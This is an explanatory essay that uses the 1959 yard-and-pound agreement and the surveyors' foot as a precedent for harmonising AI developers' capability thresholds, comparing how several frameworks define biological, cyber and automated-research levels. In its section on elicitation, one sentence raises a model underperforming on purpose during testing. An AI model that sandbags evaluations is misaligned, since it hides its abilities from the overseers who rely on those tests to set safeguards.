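# The 1959 yard-and-pound agreement as a precedent for common AI capability thresholds

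## Units, physical standards and capability thresholds

The international yard and pound are units of length and mass that six English-speaking countries adopted in 1959. Until then, the American and British yards had differed by a few parts in a million, which was too little to notice when measuring cloth but mattered in precision engineering. The countries ended the difference by giving the yard and the pound exact metric values.

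A dozen or more companies that build advanced AI have published policies on what they will do when a model becomes dangerously capable, but each company describes the dangerous level in its own words. Could they agree on common definitions of those levels, as six countries did for the yard in 1959? Answering this requires a few terms from metrology, the science of measurement, and from the testing of AI models.

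### A length and a metal bar

The word "yard" can mean a length or a metal bar of that length. The US National Bureau of Standards' circular *Units and Systems of Weights and Measures* (1985) treats the difference as essential. A unit is a quantity in which people express other quantities. It is in general "fixed by definition" and "independent of such physical conditions as temperature". A standard is "a physical embodiment of a unit", and embodies it truly "only under specified conditions". Because metal expands when it warms and a bar sags under its own weight, a yard bar is one yard long only at a particular temperature and with its supports in particular positions. If the supports move, the bar may need a different temperature to be a yard long again.

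Defining a unit by a physical object causes trouble when the object changes. Morley and Trumpfheller (2024), in *Metrology in Short*, imagine that a 10-gram piece breaks off the metal cylinder that defines the kilogram. The cylinder would then have a mass of 990 grams, but also of exactly one kilogram, because a kilogram is whatever that cylinder's mass is. Wear and dirt cause the same problem less visibly. Metrologists have avoided it by basing their definitions on constants of nature, which cannot be damaged, instead of objects. Since 1983 the metre has been the distance that light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second.

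A country can also define a unit by an agreed ratio to another unit, so that it doesn't need a separate physical standard for each. The National Bureau of Standards points out that if the yard and the metre were both primary units, the ratio between them would keep changing. The United States has therefore derived its yard from the metre since 1893.

Engineers also use "standard" to mean a document that lays down a specification or procedure. Morley and Trumpfheller distinguish these documentary standards from measurement standards, though they add that about 60 percent of the documents refer to measurements. People who call for "AI standards" nearly always want documents, and there is no physical standard for a dangerous level of ability.

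### Why anyone should believe a shop ruler

A carpenter who measures a shelf with a steel ruler and reads 600 millimetres can trust the reading because the ruler's maker compared its marks with those of a better ruler, which someone else had compared with something better still. Shinwa Rules' *Traceability Chart for Rules and Tape Measures* shows the whole sequence for one Japanese manufacturer. It starts with an atomic clock and an optical frequency comb, a device for measuring the frequency of light, followed by two stabilised lasers, a standard rule, the firm's own calibration standard and finally the ruler in the shop. The clock comes first because the metre is defined by fixing the speed of light. Dividing that speed by a laser's frequency gives the laser's wavelength in metres, which then serves as a very fine graduation.

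Each comparison in this sequence is a calibration, in which someone checks an instrument against a better-known standard and records the difference. In *Going the Distance on National Tape Measure Day*, Sawyer describes how the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Bureau's successor, calibrates tape measures. Staff view a tape's marks through a microscope, measure the true distance with a laser system, and record the discrepancy so that the tape's owner can correct for it.

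Some doubt always remains after the correction, and metrologists' estimate of its size is called the measurement uncertainty. NIST's laser system measures a metre to within 300 nanometres. When the staff use it to calibrate a manufacturer's master standard with clean, sharp marks, the uncertainty grows to about 500 nanometres per metre. The manufacturer then makes millions of tapes, and American rules allow a six-foot tape used in trade to be off by a thirty-second of an inch, which is more than 400,000 nanometres per metre. As Sawyer notes, accuracy is lost with every transfer, but the tape is still accurate enough for a carpenter.

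Traceability connects a measurement, such as the measured length of a shelf, to the definition of the metre. *Metrological Traceability*, a NIST guide by Possolo, Bruce and Watters, gives the international definition, which requires "a documented unbroken chain of calibrations, each contributing to the measurement uncertainty". The guide stresses two points that buyers of instruments often miss. Only a result can be traceable, so a laboratory or a certified ruler does not by itself make every reading traceable. A traceable result may also be too uncertain to be useful, as when a shop ruler is used to measure a piston, because traceability sets no limit on uncertainty.

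Length is an easier example than counting, because everybody knows what length is before they measure it. Possolo and colleagues describe a technician who finds 63 neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, among 100 white cells, give or take 8. The figure means nothing without a standard for what counts as a neutrophil, and the metric system contains no such standard. They also discuss properties whose values can be ranked but not sensibly subtracted, such as the hardness of minerals or the category of a hurricane. AI testing resembles both cases more than it resembles measuring length, because a score is usually a count of tasks passed and a verdict is often a rank such as "high" or "critical".

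### What developers do with a capability threshold

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability at which a developer or a law requires new safeguards. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, compares such thresholds with ones based on training compute or estimated risk. The amount of computing used in training is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. Estimated risk, meaning the probability of some amount of harm, is closest to what people care about, but nobody yet knows how to estimate it reliably. Ability is a compromise between these, and most developers have settled on it.

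The thresholds appear in safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on which safeguards each capability triggers. According to the International AI Safety Report (2025), the number of companies with a framework more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve. Typically, a developer works with outside experts to identify how a model might contribute to a severe harm, such as a biological attack, and specifies in writing the ability it would need to do so. The developer then tests new models for that ability. If a model has it, the developer must protect the model's weights (the trained numbers that make up the model) against theft and limit what users can get the model to do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve frameworks, found that nine set capability thresholds, nine set conditions for holding back a release, and eight set conditions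 for stopping development.

Regulators have built on this practice, but they still let developers choose the thresholds. Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI are expected to define "measurable" tiers of risk in terms of capabilities. A California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds.

### How developers test for an ability

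An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do in some domain. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a range of them, from cheap benchmarks to expensive trials with human participants. Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks that a computer can mark, and a developer can complete them in days. But developers may run and score the same benchmark in different ways, the paper notes, so their results are hard to compare unless someone standardises the procedure.

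Much of the variation comes from elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, extra training and computing time that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. A model with internet access will perform differently from the same model without it. A model that refuses dangerous questions may score near zero on a subject it knows well, so some developers keep versions with fewer restrictions purely for testing. The evaluation organisation METR found that, on certain agentic tasks, changes in elicitation affected the results much more than changes of model version did. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites that finding and concludes that a claim about capability that leaves out the elicitation is only a claim about one testing set-up.

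NIST's 500-nanometre margin for the ruler runs in both directions, whereas weak elicitation can only make a model look less able than it is. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore treats a developer's result as a lower bound and asks developers to publish the test conditions along with the score. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers did not find it, or that the model underperformed on purpose. Scores can also be too high, for example when the test questions have leaked into the training data, but missing an ability is the greater concern for a safety team.

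Many thresholds depend on uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it, rather than on the model's own score. Testers measure uplift much as a drug trial measures a treatment, by giving one group the model and a control group only ordinary resources such as the internet. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a paper by people who have tried this, says that uplift "is not well defined" and so is hard to measure. It recommends first specifying who might do what harm, then defining uplift from that.

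### From a phrase to an operational definition

For the National Bureau of Standards, the first requirement of any system of measures was that its units "be definite". Consider by that light a threshold of a common type: the model can meaningfully help a novice cause serious harm. Everyone understands the sentence, and two honest testers could apply it to the same model and disagree. It lacks an operational definition, one that says which test, run how, with what result, counts as meeting the term. To supply one, somebody has to specify at least:

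- the task, and how closely it resembles the real harm;
- the people, including what makes someone a novice;
- the tools that each group may use, and the elicitation behind the model;
- the time they have;
- the scoring;
- the pass mark, meaning the result at which help becomes "meaningful".

Two experiments published in February 2026 show how much these choices matter. Both tested whether AI helps novices with biology that could be put to harmful use. They used models from around the middle of 2025, which are now well out of date, so the results don't show what current models can do, but comparing the experiments is still instructive. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) had its participants work in a real laboratory, while *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) had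 its participants work at a computer.

| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Hands-on laboratory procedures | Eight sets of written, multiple-choice and coding problems |
| People | 153 novices, mostly undergraduates | 57 biology novices, 47 of them with a technical background |
| Tools | Internet alone, or internet plus models from three developers | Internet alone, or a choice of AI models |
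| Time | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
| Scoring | Completion of three core tasks | Accuracy of answers |

In the laboratory experiment, 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) finished the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent), a difference well within chance. In the computer experiment, people with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people without it, and the low end of the 95 percent confidence interval was 2.63. A developer could cite either experiment in good faith as evidence on whether its model "meaningfully helps a novice", but the two would support opposite conclusions.

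A single experiment can give two answers, depending on how it is scored. Hong and colleagues also tracked how far each participant got, and the AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps they monitored. The models gave no detectable help when measured by completed work, but probably gave some when measured by progress. Zhang and colleagues found that the models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, so testing the model alone would have given a different result from testing a person with the model.

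Even a perfectly specified experiment would not settle which result counts as passing. When Hong and colleagues pooled their data after the fact, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 and a roughly 85 percent probability that it helped at all. On the same data, a developer that required a statistically significant rise in completed work would have placed these models below the threshold, while one that required better-than-even odds of any improvement would have placed them above it.

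## How six countries fixed the yard and the pound in 1959

The disagreement over the yard was simpler. Nobody disputed what a yard was or how to measure one, and the American and British yards had started out as the same length. They diverged partly because a British bronze bar shrank and partly because an American law used a round number.

### One yard becomes two

Congress has had the power to "fix the Standard of Weights and Measures" since 1789, but for decades its members could not agree on a plan. Around 1830 the Treasury compared the measures used at American customs houses and found large discrepancies. In 1832 it chose a yard without waiting for a law. *Weights and Measures Standards of the United States* (Judson, 1976) describes the source of that yard, an 82-inch brass scale by the London instrument maker Troughton. Ferdinand Hassler, head of the US Coast Survey, had brought the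 scale to America in 1815, and he took the distance between its 27th and 63rd inch marks as the yard. He meant this to equal the English yard, but nobody had ever compared the scale directly with the English standard.

In October 1834 the Houses of Parliament burned down, and the fire ruined the official yard and pound. British metrologists took until 1855 to complete the replacements. Britain then gave the United States two copies of the new yard and one of the new pound, which arrived in 1856. One of the yards, Bronze Yard No. 11, had the same design and material as the new imperial yard. When the Americans compared it with Hassler's scale, they found that his 36 inches were 0.00087 inch too long, or about 24 parts in a million. They trusted the British bar more than Hassler's scale and used No. 11 as the American standard from about 1857.

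For a generation, Britain and the United States again had the same yard, as closely as bronze bars could match. American officials took No. 11 back to England in 1876 and 1888 to check it against the imperial yard, and found that the bars had changed relative to each other. The comparisons alone could not show which bar had changed length, but the changes were too large to attribute only to No. 11, so the Americans began to suspect the British bar. Later measurements confirmed that it was getting shorter.

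By law, the bar was still exactly one yard long, just as Morley and Trumpfheller's chipped cylinder is still exactly one kilogram. The British yard therefore shrank with the bar, and everything else measured in British yards came out very slightly longer.

### The Mendenhall Order

The Americans had a better standard available. In 1866 Congress had made the metric system legal, with a conversion table in which a metre was 39.37 inches. In 1875 the United States and sixteen other countries signed the Metre Convention, a treaty that set up a permanent bureau near Paris to make and compare new metre bars and kilograms. The metre bars were made of platinum-iridium, with a modified X cross-section to keep them rigid. In 1889 the bureau distributed metre bars and kilograms to the member countries by lot. The United States drew two of each, and President Harrison received the first metre and the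 first kilogram at the White House in January 1890.

On 5 April 1893 Thomas Mendenhall, the Superintendent of Weights and Measures, announced that his office would treat the international metre and kilogram as the country's fundamental standards and derive the yard and the pound from them. He wrote in the order, reproduced in the U.S. Metric Association's *The Mendenhall Order*, that the poor quality of the old standards had "practically forced" his office to work this way for several years. He took his ratio of 39.37 inches to the metre from the 1866 act, which made the 36-inch yard 3600/3937 metre, or about 0.9144018 metre.

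Mendenhall expected the order to have no practical effect on customary measures. He wrote that careful study had so far found no error in Congress's ratio. Yet Judson mentions a measurement from just before the order that put the American yard at 0.91439980 metre, and so the metre at 39.37009 inches. The observers, who knew that Congress had used 39.37, remarked that the round figure was precise enough for surveying and had "the advantage of being convenient and easily remembered".

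If their measurement was correct, the order made the American yard about 2 parts in a million longer than the bar it replaced. Their figure for the yard was within a quarter of one part in a million of the value six countries chose 66 years later.

The shrinking of the British bar seems to explain only part of the difference between the American and British yards, though it is usually given as the whole cause. Judson puts the greatest difference before 1959 at about 0.00013 inch, with the American yard longer. Based on the 1893 measurement, rounding the metre to 39.37 inches would account for about 0.00008 inch of that, and the change in the British bar presumably accounts for most of the rest.

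### Industry settles on 25.4 millimetres

A gap of 0.00013 inch in a yard is less than 4 parts in a million, but it became a nuisance in the twentieth century, especially for makers of gauge blocks. Machine shops use these steel blocks of accurately known length to set and check their instruments. The American inch was about 25.4000508 millimetres, according to the U.S. Metric Association. A British order of 1898 had put the metre at 39.370113 inches, which made the British inch about 25.39998 millimetres, so 25.4 was the obvious short number between the two.

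Industry adopted the 25.4-millimetre inch long before governments did. The British Standards Institution approved it in 1930, the American Standards Association approved it for industrial conversions in 1933, and by 1935 industry in sixteen countries was using it. The US National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, the forerunner of NASA, followed in 1952. None of these bodies could change the official inch. They published a conversion factor for workshops, which gave an inch within about 2 parts in a million of the official British or American one.

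In 1946 a conference of Commonwealth scientists recommended that member countries adopt the 25.4-millimetre inch, and with it a yard of 0.9144 metre. The Canadian Standards Association accepted the recommendation in 1951. So by the time the six standards laboratories announced their international yard, Canadian engineers had used the same value for about eight years, and much of British and American industry had used the corresponding inch for over twenty.

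### The new yard in numbers

Thirty-six inches of 25.4 millimetres make 914.4 millimetres, so the international yard is exactly 0.9144 metre and the international foot exactly 0.3048 metre. To compare the new yard with the American yard of 1893, divide one by the other:

0.9144 ÷ (3600/3937) = (0.9144 × 3937) ÷ 3600 = 3599.9928 ÷ 3600 = 0.999998

The new yard is therefore shorter than the old American yard by 2 parts in a million, so 500,000 old yards are about 500,001 new ones. Differences this small are easy to get wrong. *Deprecation of the United States (U.S.) Survey Foot* (2019), a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette, gives the ratio of the new length to the old as 0.9999998 instead of 0.999998.

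The British figure is less certain, because the legal yard was a bar whose length was changing. Two reasonable estimates are the conversion in the 1898 order and the American yard minus Judson's greatest difference of 0.00013 inch (about 3.3 millionths of a metre).

| Yard | Length in metres | Compared with 0.9144 metre |
|---|---|---|
| US yard (1893) | 0.9144018 | 2.0 parts in a million longer |
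| International yard (1959) | 0.9144 exactly | – |
| Imperial yard, by the 1898 order | 0.9143992 | 0.9 parts in a million shorter |
| Imperial yard, at its greatest difference from the US yard | about 0.9143985 | 1.6 parts in a million shorter |

By either calculation, the new yard fell between the old American and British ones. The Americans shortened their yard a little, the British lengthened theirs by a similar or smaller amount, and neither country had to accept the other's. Engineers had picked 25.4 millimetres to the inch because the number had few digits, and it was largely luck that the resulting yard fell in between.

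The National Bureau of Standards announced the change for the United States in *Refinement of Values for the Yard and the Pound*. It pointed out that 2 parts in a million was less than the uncertainty in many of the reference standards it calibrated, including those it supplied to the states, and it expected "no effect at all upon ordinary trade and commerce". American rules allow an error more than 200 times as large in a six-foot tape.

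Another advantage of defining the yard as a fraction of the metre was that nobody had to amend the agreement when the definition of the metre changed. In October 1960, fifteen months after the yard changed, an international conference stopped defining the metre by a metal bar and redefined it as 1,650,763.73 wavelengths of an orange-red light from krypton. The yard became 0.9144 of that number of wavelengths. The definition of the metre changed again in 1983.

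### The pound, and whether seven had anything to do with it

The American pound also began with a poor physical standard. In 1827 Albert Gallatin, the US minister in London, obtained a brass copy of the British troy pound, the pound used for precious metals. Congress made it the standard for coinage the next year, and officials derived the ordinary, or avoirdupois, pound from it. The copy had a knob screwed into its body, so metrologists could not weigh it in water to find its density, because water might have leaked in. Its unplated brass was also liable to oxidise.

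Mendenhall's order tied the pound to the kilogram as well. His office adjusted the ratio in 1894 to match the British pound more closely.

Published values for the old British pound conflict, so the safest source is Judson, who was writing for the laboratory that kept the American standards. In 1883 a comparison of the British pound with the international kilogram gave 0.4535924277 kilogram, and both countries accepted the result. Britain officially rounded it to 0.45359243 in 1889, while the United States kept the longer figure until 1959. The two official values therefore differed by 2.3 millionths of a gram, or about 5 parts in a billion, far less than the yards did.

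The international pound is exactly 0.45359237 kilogram. It is about 58 millionths of a gram lighter than the old American pound and 60 millionths lighter than the official British pound, a difference of a little more than 1 part in 10 million in each case. The new yard, by contrast, fell between the two old yards.

A common explanation is that the number divides by seven. An avoirdupois pound contains 7,000 grains, and the grain is also the basis of the troy and apothecaries' pounds, which contain 5,760 each. If the pound's value in kilograms divides evenly by seven, the grain has a short exact value too:

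453.59237 grams ÷ 7,000 = 0.06479891 gram

If the pound had been 0.45359238 kilogram, the grain (0.0647989114285714… gram) and the troy ounce of 480 grains would both have been repeating decimals when expressed in grams.

The arithmetic is right, but it is harder to establish why the number was chosen. In its 1959 notice, the Bureau remarked that the new factor "is exactly divisible by 7" and gave the resulting value of the grain. It did not say that anyone chose the number for that reason. One in every seven eight-decimal values divides this way, so it could be a coincidence.

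The value 0.45359244 also divides by seven, and it lies within about 12 millionths of a gram of both old pounds. If the laboratories had wanted only an exact grain with as little disturbance as possible, they would have chosen that value. Instead they chose 0.45359237, which moved the pound roughly five times as far.

Divisibility may well explain the choice between neighbouring values, but it cannot explain why the new pound was lighter than the old ones. One possible reason is that the laboratories had newer weighings of the British metal pound, which might not have matched the official value from the 1880s.

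### Who agreed, and in what form

Judson writes that the directors of the national standards laboratories of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States entered into the agreement after "many years of preliminary discussion". It took effect on 1 July 1959 and was for scientific and technical use. *International Units*, a news item published in Physics Today at the time, also reports that the directors "have agreed to adopt" the new values for their non-metric calibrations. Later writers often call it an agreement among six nations, as the 2019 Federal Register notice does, which makes it sound more formal than it was.

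The laboratory directors made the 1959 agreement without a treaty because they promised only what they already controlled, the units in which their own staff would report calibrations. The Metre Convention, by contrast, was a treaty. Diplomats negotiated it in Paris, the US Senate consented to it, President Hayes proclaimed it in 1878, and the member governments paid for the bureau it created. Under the 1959 agreement, American manufacturers who sent gauge blocks to the National Bureau of Standards from 1 July would get the lengths back in the same new inches as British manufacturers who went to Britain's national laboratory.

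The United States made the change through a notice in the Federal Register, without a vote in Congress. Allen Astin signed it as director of the Bureau, Rear Admiral Arnold Karo signed it for the Coast and Geodetic Survey, and the Secretary of Commerce approved it on 25 June 1959.

The United States had usually settled such matters this way. *The Federal Basis for Weights and Measures* (Smith, 1958) describes the choice of a yard in 1832 and Mendenhall's order in 1893 as administrative decisions by Treasury officials. NIST's public FAQ, *U.S. Survey Foot*, explains that only Congress may fix the standard of weights and measures, but that it has delegated the work by statute, at first to the Coast Survey and since 1901 to the Bureau and its successor, NIST.

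Officials could bring the two yards together without a new law. The only relevant law Congress had passed was the 1866 act, and the Bureau noted that its new ratios agreed with those in the act to the accuracy with which Congress had stated them. An inch of 25.4 millimetres makes the metre 39.370079 inches, which rounds to Congress's 39.37, the figure that had helped to make the two yards differ. A pound of 0.45359237 kilogram makes the kilogram 2.204623 pounds, which rounds to Congress's 2.2046.

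Other countries legislated later. Australia made regulations for the new yard and pound in 1961, with effect from 1 January 1964. Britain wrote both values into its Weights and Measures Act of 1963, which also took effect in 1964. For more than four years until then, British metrologists calibrated in international yards while the legal yard was still defined by a bronze bar. Britain's *Weights and Measures Act 1985* keeps the pound at 0.45359237 kilogram and defines the troy ounce as 12/175 of a pound. Since a troy ounce is 480 grains and a pound is 7,000, the Act also implies an exact value for the grain.

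### Why surveyors kept the old foot

The notice, which the Coast and Geodetic Survey signed, made an exception for American geodetic surveys, the large-scale kind that take account of the earth's curvature. They would keep using the foot of 1893, which is 1200/3937 metre and which the notice renamed the US survey foot. The exception was to last until it became "desirable and expedient" to readjust the country's basic survey networks.

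The surveyors had a good reason to ask for this. An error of 2 parts in a million grows with the number it applies to. Over a mile it comes to about 0.01 foot, or an eighth of an inch, which is nothing in a dispute over a fence. But surveyors also record positions as coordinates, meaning distances north and east of a fixed origin that may be hundreds of miles away. On the grids that American states use, called State Plane coordinates, these distances often exceed a million feet. For a coordinate of 2,000,000 feet the difference is

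2,000,000 × 2/1,000,000 = 4 feet

Anyone who reads that coordinate in the wrong kind of foot will therefore look for the point 4 feet from where it is. Suddenly changing the foot in 1959 would have meant either recalculating every published coordinate or leaving people to guess which foot each one used. A readjustment would change all the coordinates anyway, so it made sense to wait and change the foot then.

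Officials had written the exception for the survey foot as a stopgap, but the unit remained in use after the readjustment in 1986. The federal survey had officially switched to metres in 1977, but surveyors still wanted feet, and the states could choose which foot to use with the new coordinates. According to the 2019 notice, 40 states specified the survey foot, 28 of them by statute and 12 through Federal Register notices. Six specified the international foot, and two made no formal choice.

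Surveyors now had to keep track of which foot applied where, because neighbouring states used different feet and some jurisdictions used one foot for horizontal positions and the other for heights. Software would default to one without the user knowing. When the government asked for comments in 2019, a surveyor submitted drawings of an industrial plant that showed the plant's own coordinates in international feet and State Plane coordinates in survey feet on the same sheets. Someone had forced the two systems to agree at a point more than 2,600,000 feet east of the origin, which put the position off by over 5 feet. Another commenter described a road survey that landed 12 feet north and 45 feet east of the road when laid over an aerial image. The two feet differ by 2 parts in a million, so an error of 45 feet implies a coordinate of more than 20 million feet.

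### Ending the exception

NIST and the National Geodetic Survey, the Coast and Geodetic Survey's successor, announced in October 2019 that they would retire the survey foot at the end of 2022. They invited comments on how to retire it, but many people commented on whether to. According to the final decision in the Federal Register (2020), 64 of the 72 responses expressed a preference. Thirty-four favoured the international foot everywhere, 21 wanted to keep the survey foot in some form, and nine wanted to replace both with the metre.

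The agencies also polled people who attended their webinars or wrote to them. Of the 540 who answered a question about their own experience, 63 percent had run into problems because of the two definitions of the foot and 33 percent had not. Respondents were interested enough in the subject to attend a webinar or write in, so such problems were probably less common among surveyors at large.

Opponents mainly argued that most states had adopted the survey foot and that an enormous body of records used it. The International Association of Oil and Gas Producers, the only trade association to object, wanted the whole country to adopt the survey foot instead. Others feared for property rights.

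The agencies had some evidence on that last worry, because six states had switched to the international foot in the late 1980s and early 1990s. None of the six had reported harm to property boundaries, which is unsurprising because the two feet differ by only 0.01 foot per mile. They did report that surveyors from other states kept using the wrong foot, so a state could not get the full benefit of switching until its neighbours switched too.

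The agencies also promised to keep supporting the survey foot indefinitely for old coordinate systems. This greatly weakened the objection about records, because nobody would have to convert an old map.

The survey foot officially ended on 31 December 2022, 63 years after its creation as a temporary measure, but it has lasted longer in practice. The agencies had meant to retire it when a new national coordinate system was introduced, for the same reason as in 1959. NIST explains that the new system will move State Plane coordinates by at least 10,000 metres everywhere, so a difference of a few feet will be negligible by comparison. The large shift should also make it hard to confuse old coordinates with new ones. The National Geodetic Survey's *Learn More about SPCS2022* confirms that the new State Plane system will support only the foot of 0.3048 metre.

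But the new system is late. In February 2023 the North Carolina Department of Public Safety said the state would keep using the survey foot with its current coordinates until the federal survey published new ones, which it then expected in 2025. NOAA's *Modernizing the National Spatial Reference System*, an updates page from the survey's parent agency, shows the core tools entering public testing only on 15 September 2026, with a warning not to use them for official work. The full release should follow in 2027, according to ASPRS's *NSRS WG Meeting Notes Feb2026* (2026), the minutes of a mapping society's working group. Until then, surveyors who use North Carolina's official coordinates will still work in the 1893 foot.

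## Letting each developer set its own thresholds

American surveyors had to work with two definitions of the foot, but they always knew the ratio between them. AI developers also define their thresholds differently, and no ratio converts one company's "significantly help" into another's "meaningful" assistance. The developers chose to set their own thresholds, and some of their reasons are good.

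Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more have joined since. All twelve companies in METR's December 2025 comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, describe safeguards for released models and explain how they may change their frameworks later. Eleven describe protections for model weights. The dangers they cover most often are biological weapons, cyber attacks and automated AI research. But Meta and G42 leave out automated research, and Cohere is concerned with malware, discriminatory results and insecure code.

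Only seven of the twelve developers commit to testing that brings out a model's full ability. xAI and Magic, which rely more heavily on benchmark scores than most of the others, are not among the seven. If tests don't bring out a model's full ability, it can fall short of a numerical threshold as well as a verbal one, even though the numerical one looks more definite.

### Five versions of one biological threshold

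The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares how the Forum's six member companies at the time worded their thresholds and finds "slight variations on the same core" threshold. Each threshold depends on whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific training to obtain, make or use a biological weapon, compared with the other resources they have. The Forum calls this an emerging consensus.

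The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) each contain such a threshold, as do the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon. The variations look less slight when the thresholds are compared side by side.

| Developer | Who gets help | Compared with what | How much help | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree | No baseline in the threshold itself | "Significantly help" | Filters on dangerous requests, vetted access, controls against theft |
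| OpenAI (April 2025) | "Novice" actors with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before release |
| Google DeepMind (version 3.0) | "Low to medium resourced actors" | A world without generative AI | Enough to add "expected harm at severe scale" | Mitigation measures |
| Microsoft (2025) | A "medium-skilled" person with a scientific or technical education | Tools available now, including freely downloadable models | "Meaningful uplift" | Mitigations and a release decision that depend on the risk level |
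| Amazon (2025) | A "non-subject matter expert" | Other public research and tools | "Material uplift", enough to succeed "reliably" | "Appropriate safeguards" |

Two developers can reach opposite conclusions about the same model just because they use different baselines. A model exactly as good as the best one anybody can already download may help a novice far more than the tools of 2021 did, which would put it over OpenAI's threshold. It would stay below Microsoft's threshold, which uses the tools available now as its baseline, because it adds nothing to them.

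Neither a fixed nor a moving baseline is obviously right. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) warns that a moving baseline allows "risk creep". Suppose that each of ten successive models raises a novice's chance of success by a tenth over what was possible before. Every developer could fairly call its own contribution insignificant, yet the chance would have grown by a factor of 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. The British had a similar problem with their bronze yard, because they could not detect a change in its length by measuring against the yard itself.

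A fixed baseline prevents this, but it may put a careful developer at a disadvantage if its rivals ignore it, and it doesn't account for changes in the world that are unrelated to AI. It is also hard to test against, because a control group recruited today can't use the internet as it was in 2021.

Microsoft and OpenAI both have levels called "high" and "critical", but they define them differently. Microsoft rates a model critical if it "significantly lowers the barriers" for a low-skilled person to make and use a known weapon. OpenAI rates help for novices with known weapons as High, and keeps Critical for models that could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat or could do the whole job without people. The two companies may have slightly different novices in mind, but if one company's model is "high" and the other's is "critical", a reader cannot conclude that the second model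 is more dangerous.

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum describe the amount of help with a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material". The Forum acknowledges that this leaves developers to use their own judgment and may make their results hard to compare. The Forum also says it is unclear which combination of evidence is enough to show that a model has crossed the threshold.

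The companies differ more on what they will do about a more capable model. A model reaches Anthropic's higher biological level when it could replace one of the few hundred or so leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic promises to respond with protections that are at least as strong as those for the lower level and cover more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers. At its own higher level, OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

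Developers also disagree on how bad an outcome must be to count. OpenAI considers a harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its ordinary sense and gives no figure. A July 2026 proposal for harmonized thresholds would settle the level of harm first.

### Cyber attacks and automated research

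OpenAI defines its thresholds for cyber attacks by what a model can do, without reference to how much it helps a novice or to a baseline year. A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. If a model reaches High for cyber attacks, OpenAI also requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour when the company uses it widely internally. OpenAI does not require these safeguards for models that reach High only in biology or automated research.

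Anthropic's July 2026 table has no row for cyber attacks, although METR listed "Cyber Operations" among the dangers covered by the version in force in 2025. The company may well take cyber attacks as seriously as before, but it does not publish a level at which they would require new safeguards under this policy. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta all cover cyber attacks. G42 does too, but its brief description is broad enough that it arguably also fits a good search engine, since safeguards apply when a model's abilities "could facilitate cybersecurity threats".

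OpenAI and Anthropic both give numbers for automated AI research, so we can work out how far apart they are. Anthropic has two tests, and a model needs to meet only one. The first is whether models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is whether AI progress has doubled in speed, or the company expects it to, for reasons that plausibly include automation. Anthropic measures the doubling against both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI.

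OpenAI's Critical level also has two alternative criteria. One is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The other is achieving a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months.

Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, and OpenAI's is a fivefold increase. Anthropic gives the example of a baseline year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. At double speed, a year would bring two years' progress, or 9² = 81. At five times the speed, a full year would bring 9⁵, or about 59,000. OpenAI does not measure progress this way, and its threshold covers months rather than a year, but the gap is clearly large. If automation tripled a company's rate of progress, the company would pass Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's.

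Anthropic's threshold is lower and has milder consequences. OpenAI again promises to halt development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic promises ambitious research on security, comprehensive logs of its AI development and outside review of its risk reports. It also promises to delay development if necessary, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.

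OpenAI also has an earlier warning level, which a model reaches when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Both companies therefore measure models partly against their own staff. The same model could replace everyone at one company but not at another, because the second has better researchers or harder work.

### Why developers want to keep their own thresholds

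Developers mainly argue that the science is not mature enough to support a common threshold. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Microsoft, as quoted in METR's comparison, prefers qualitative thresholds because they offer "important flexibility across different models and contexts". The Frontier Model Forum contrasts AI with aviation, where regulators can set an acceptable rate of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have data on past failures and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have almost no such data on the harms they fear.

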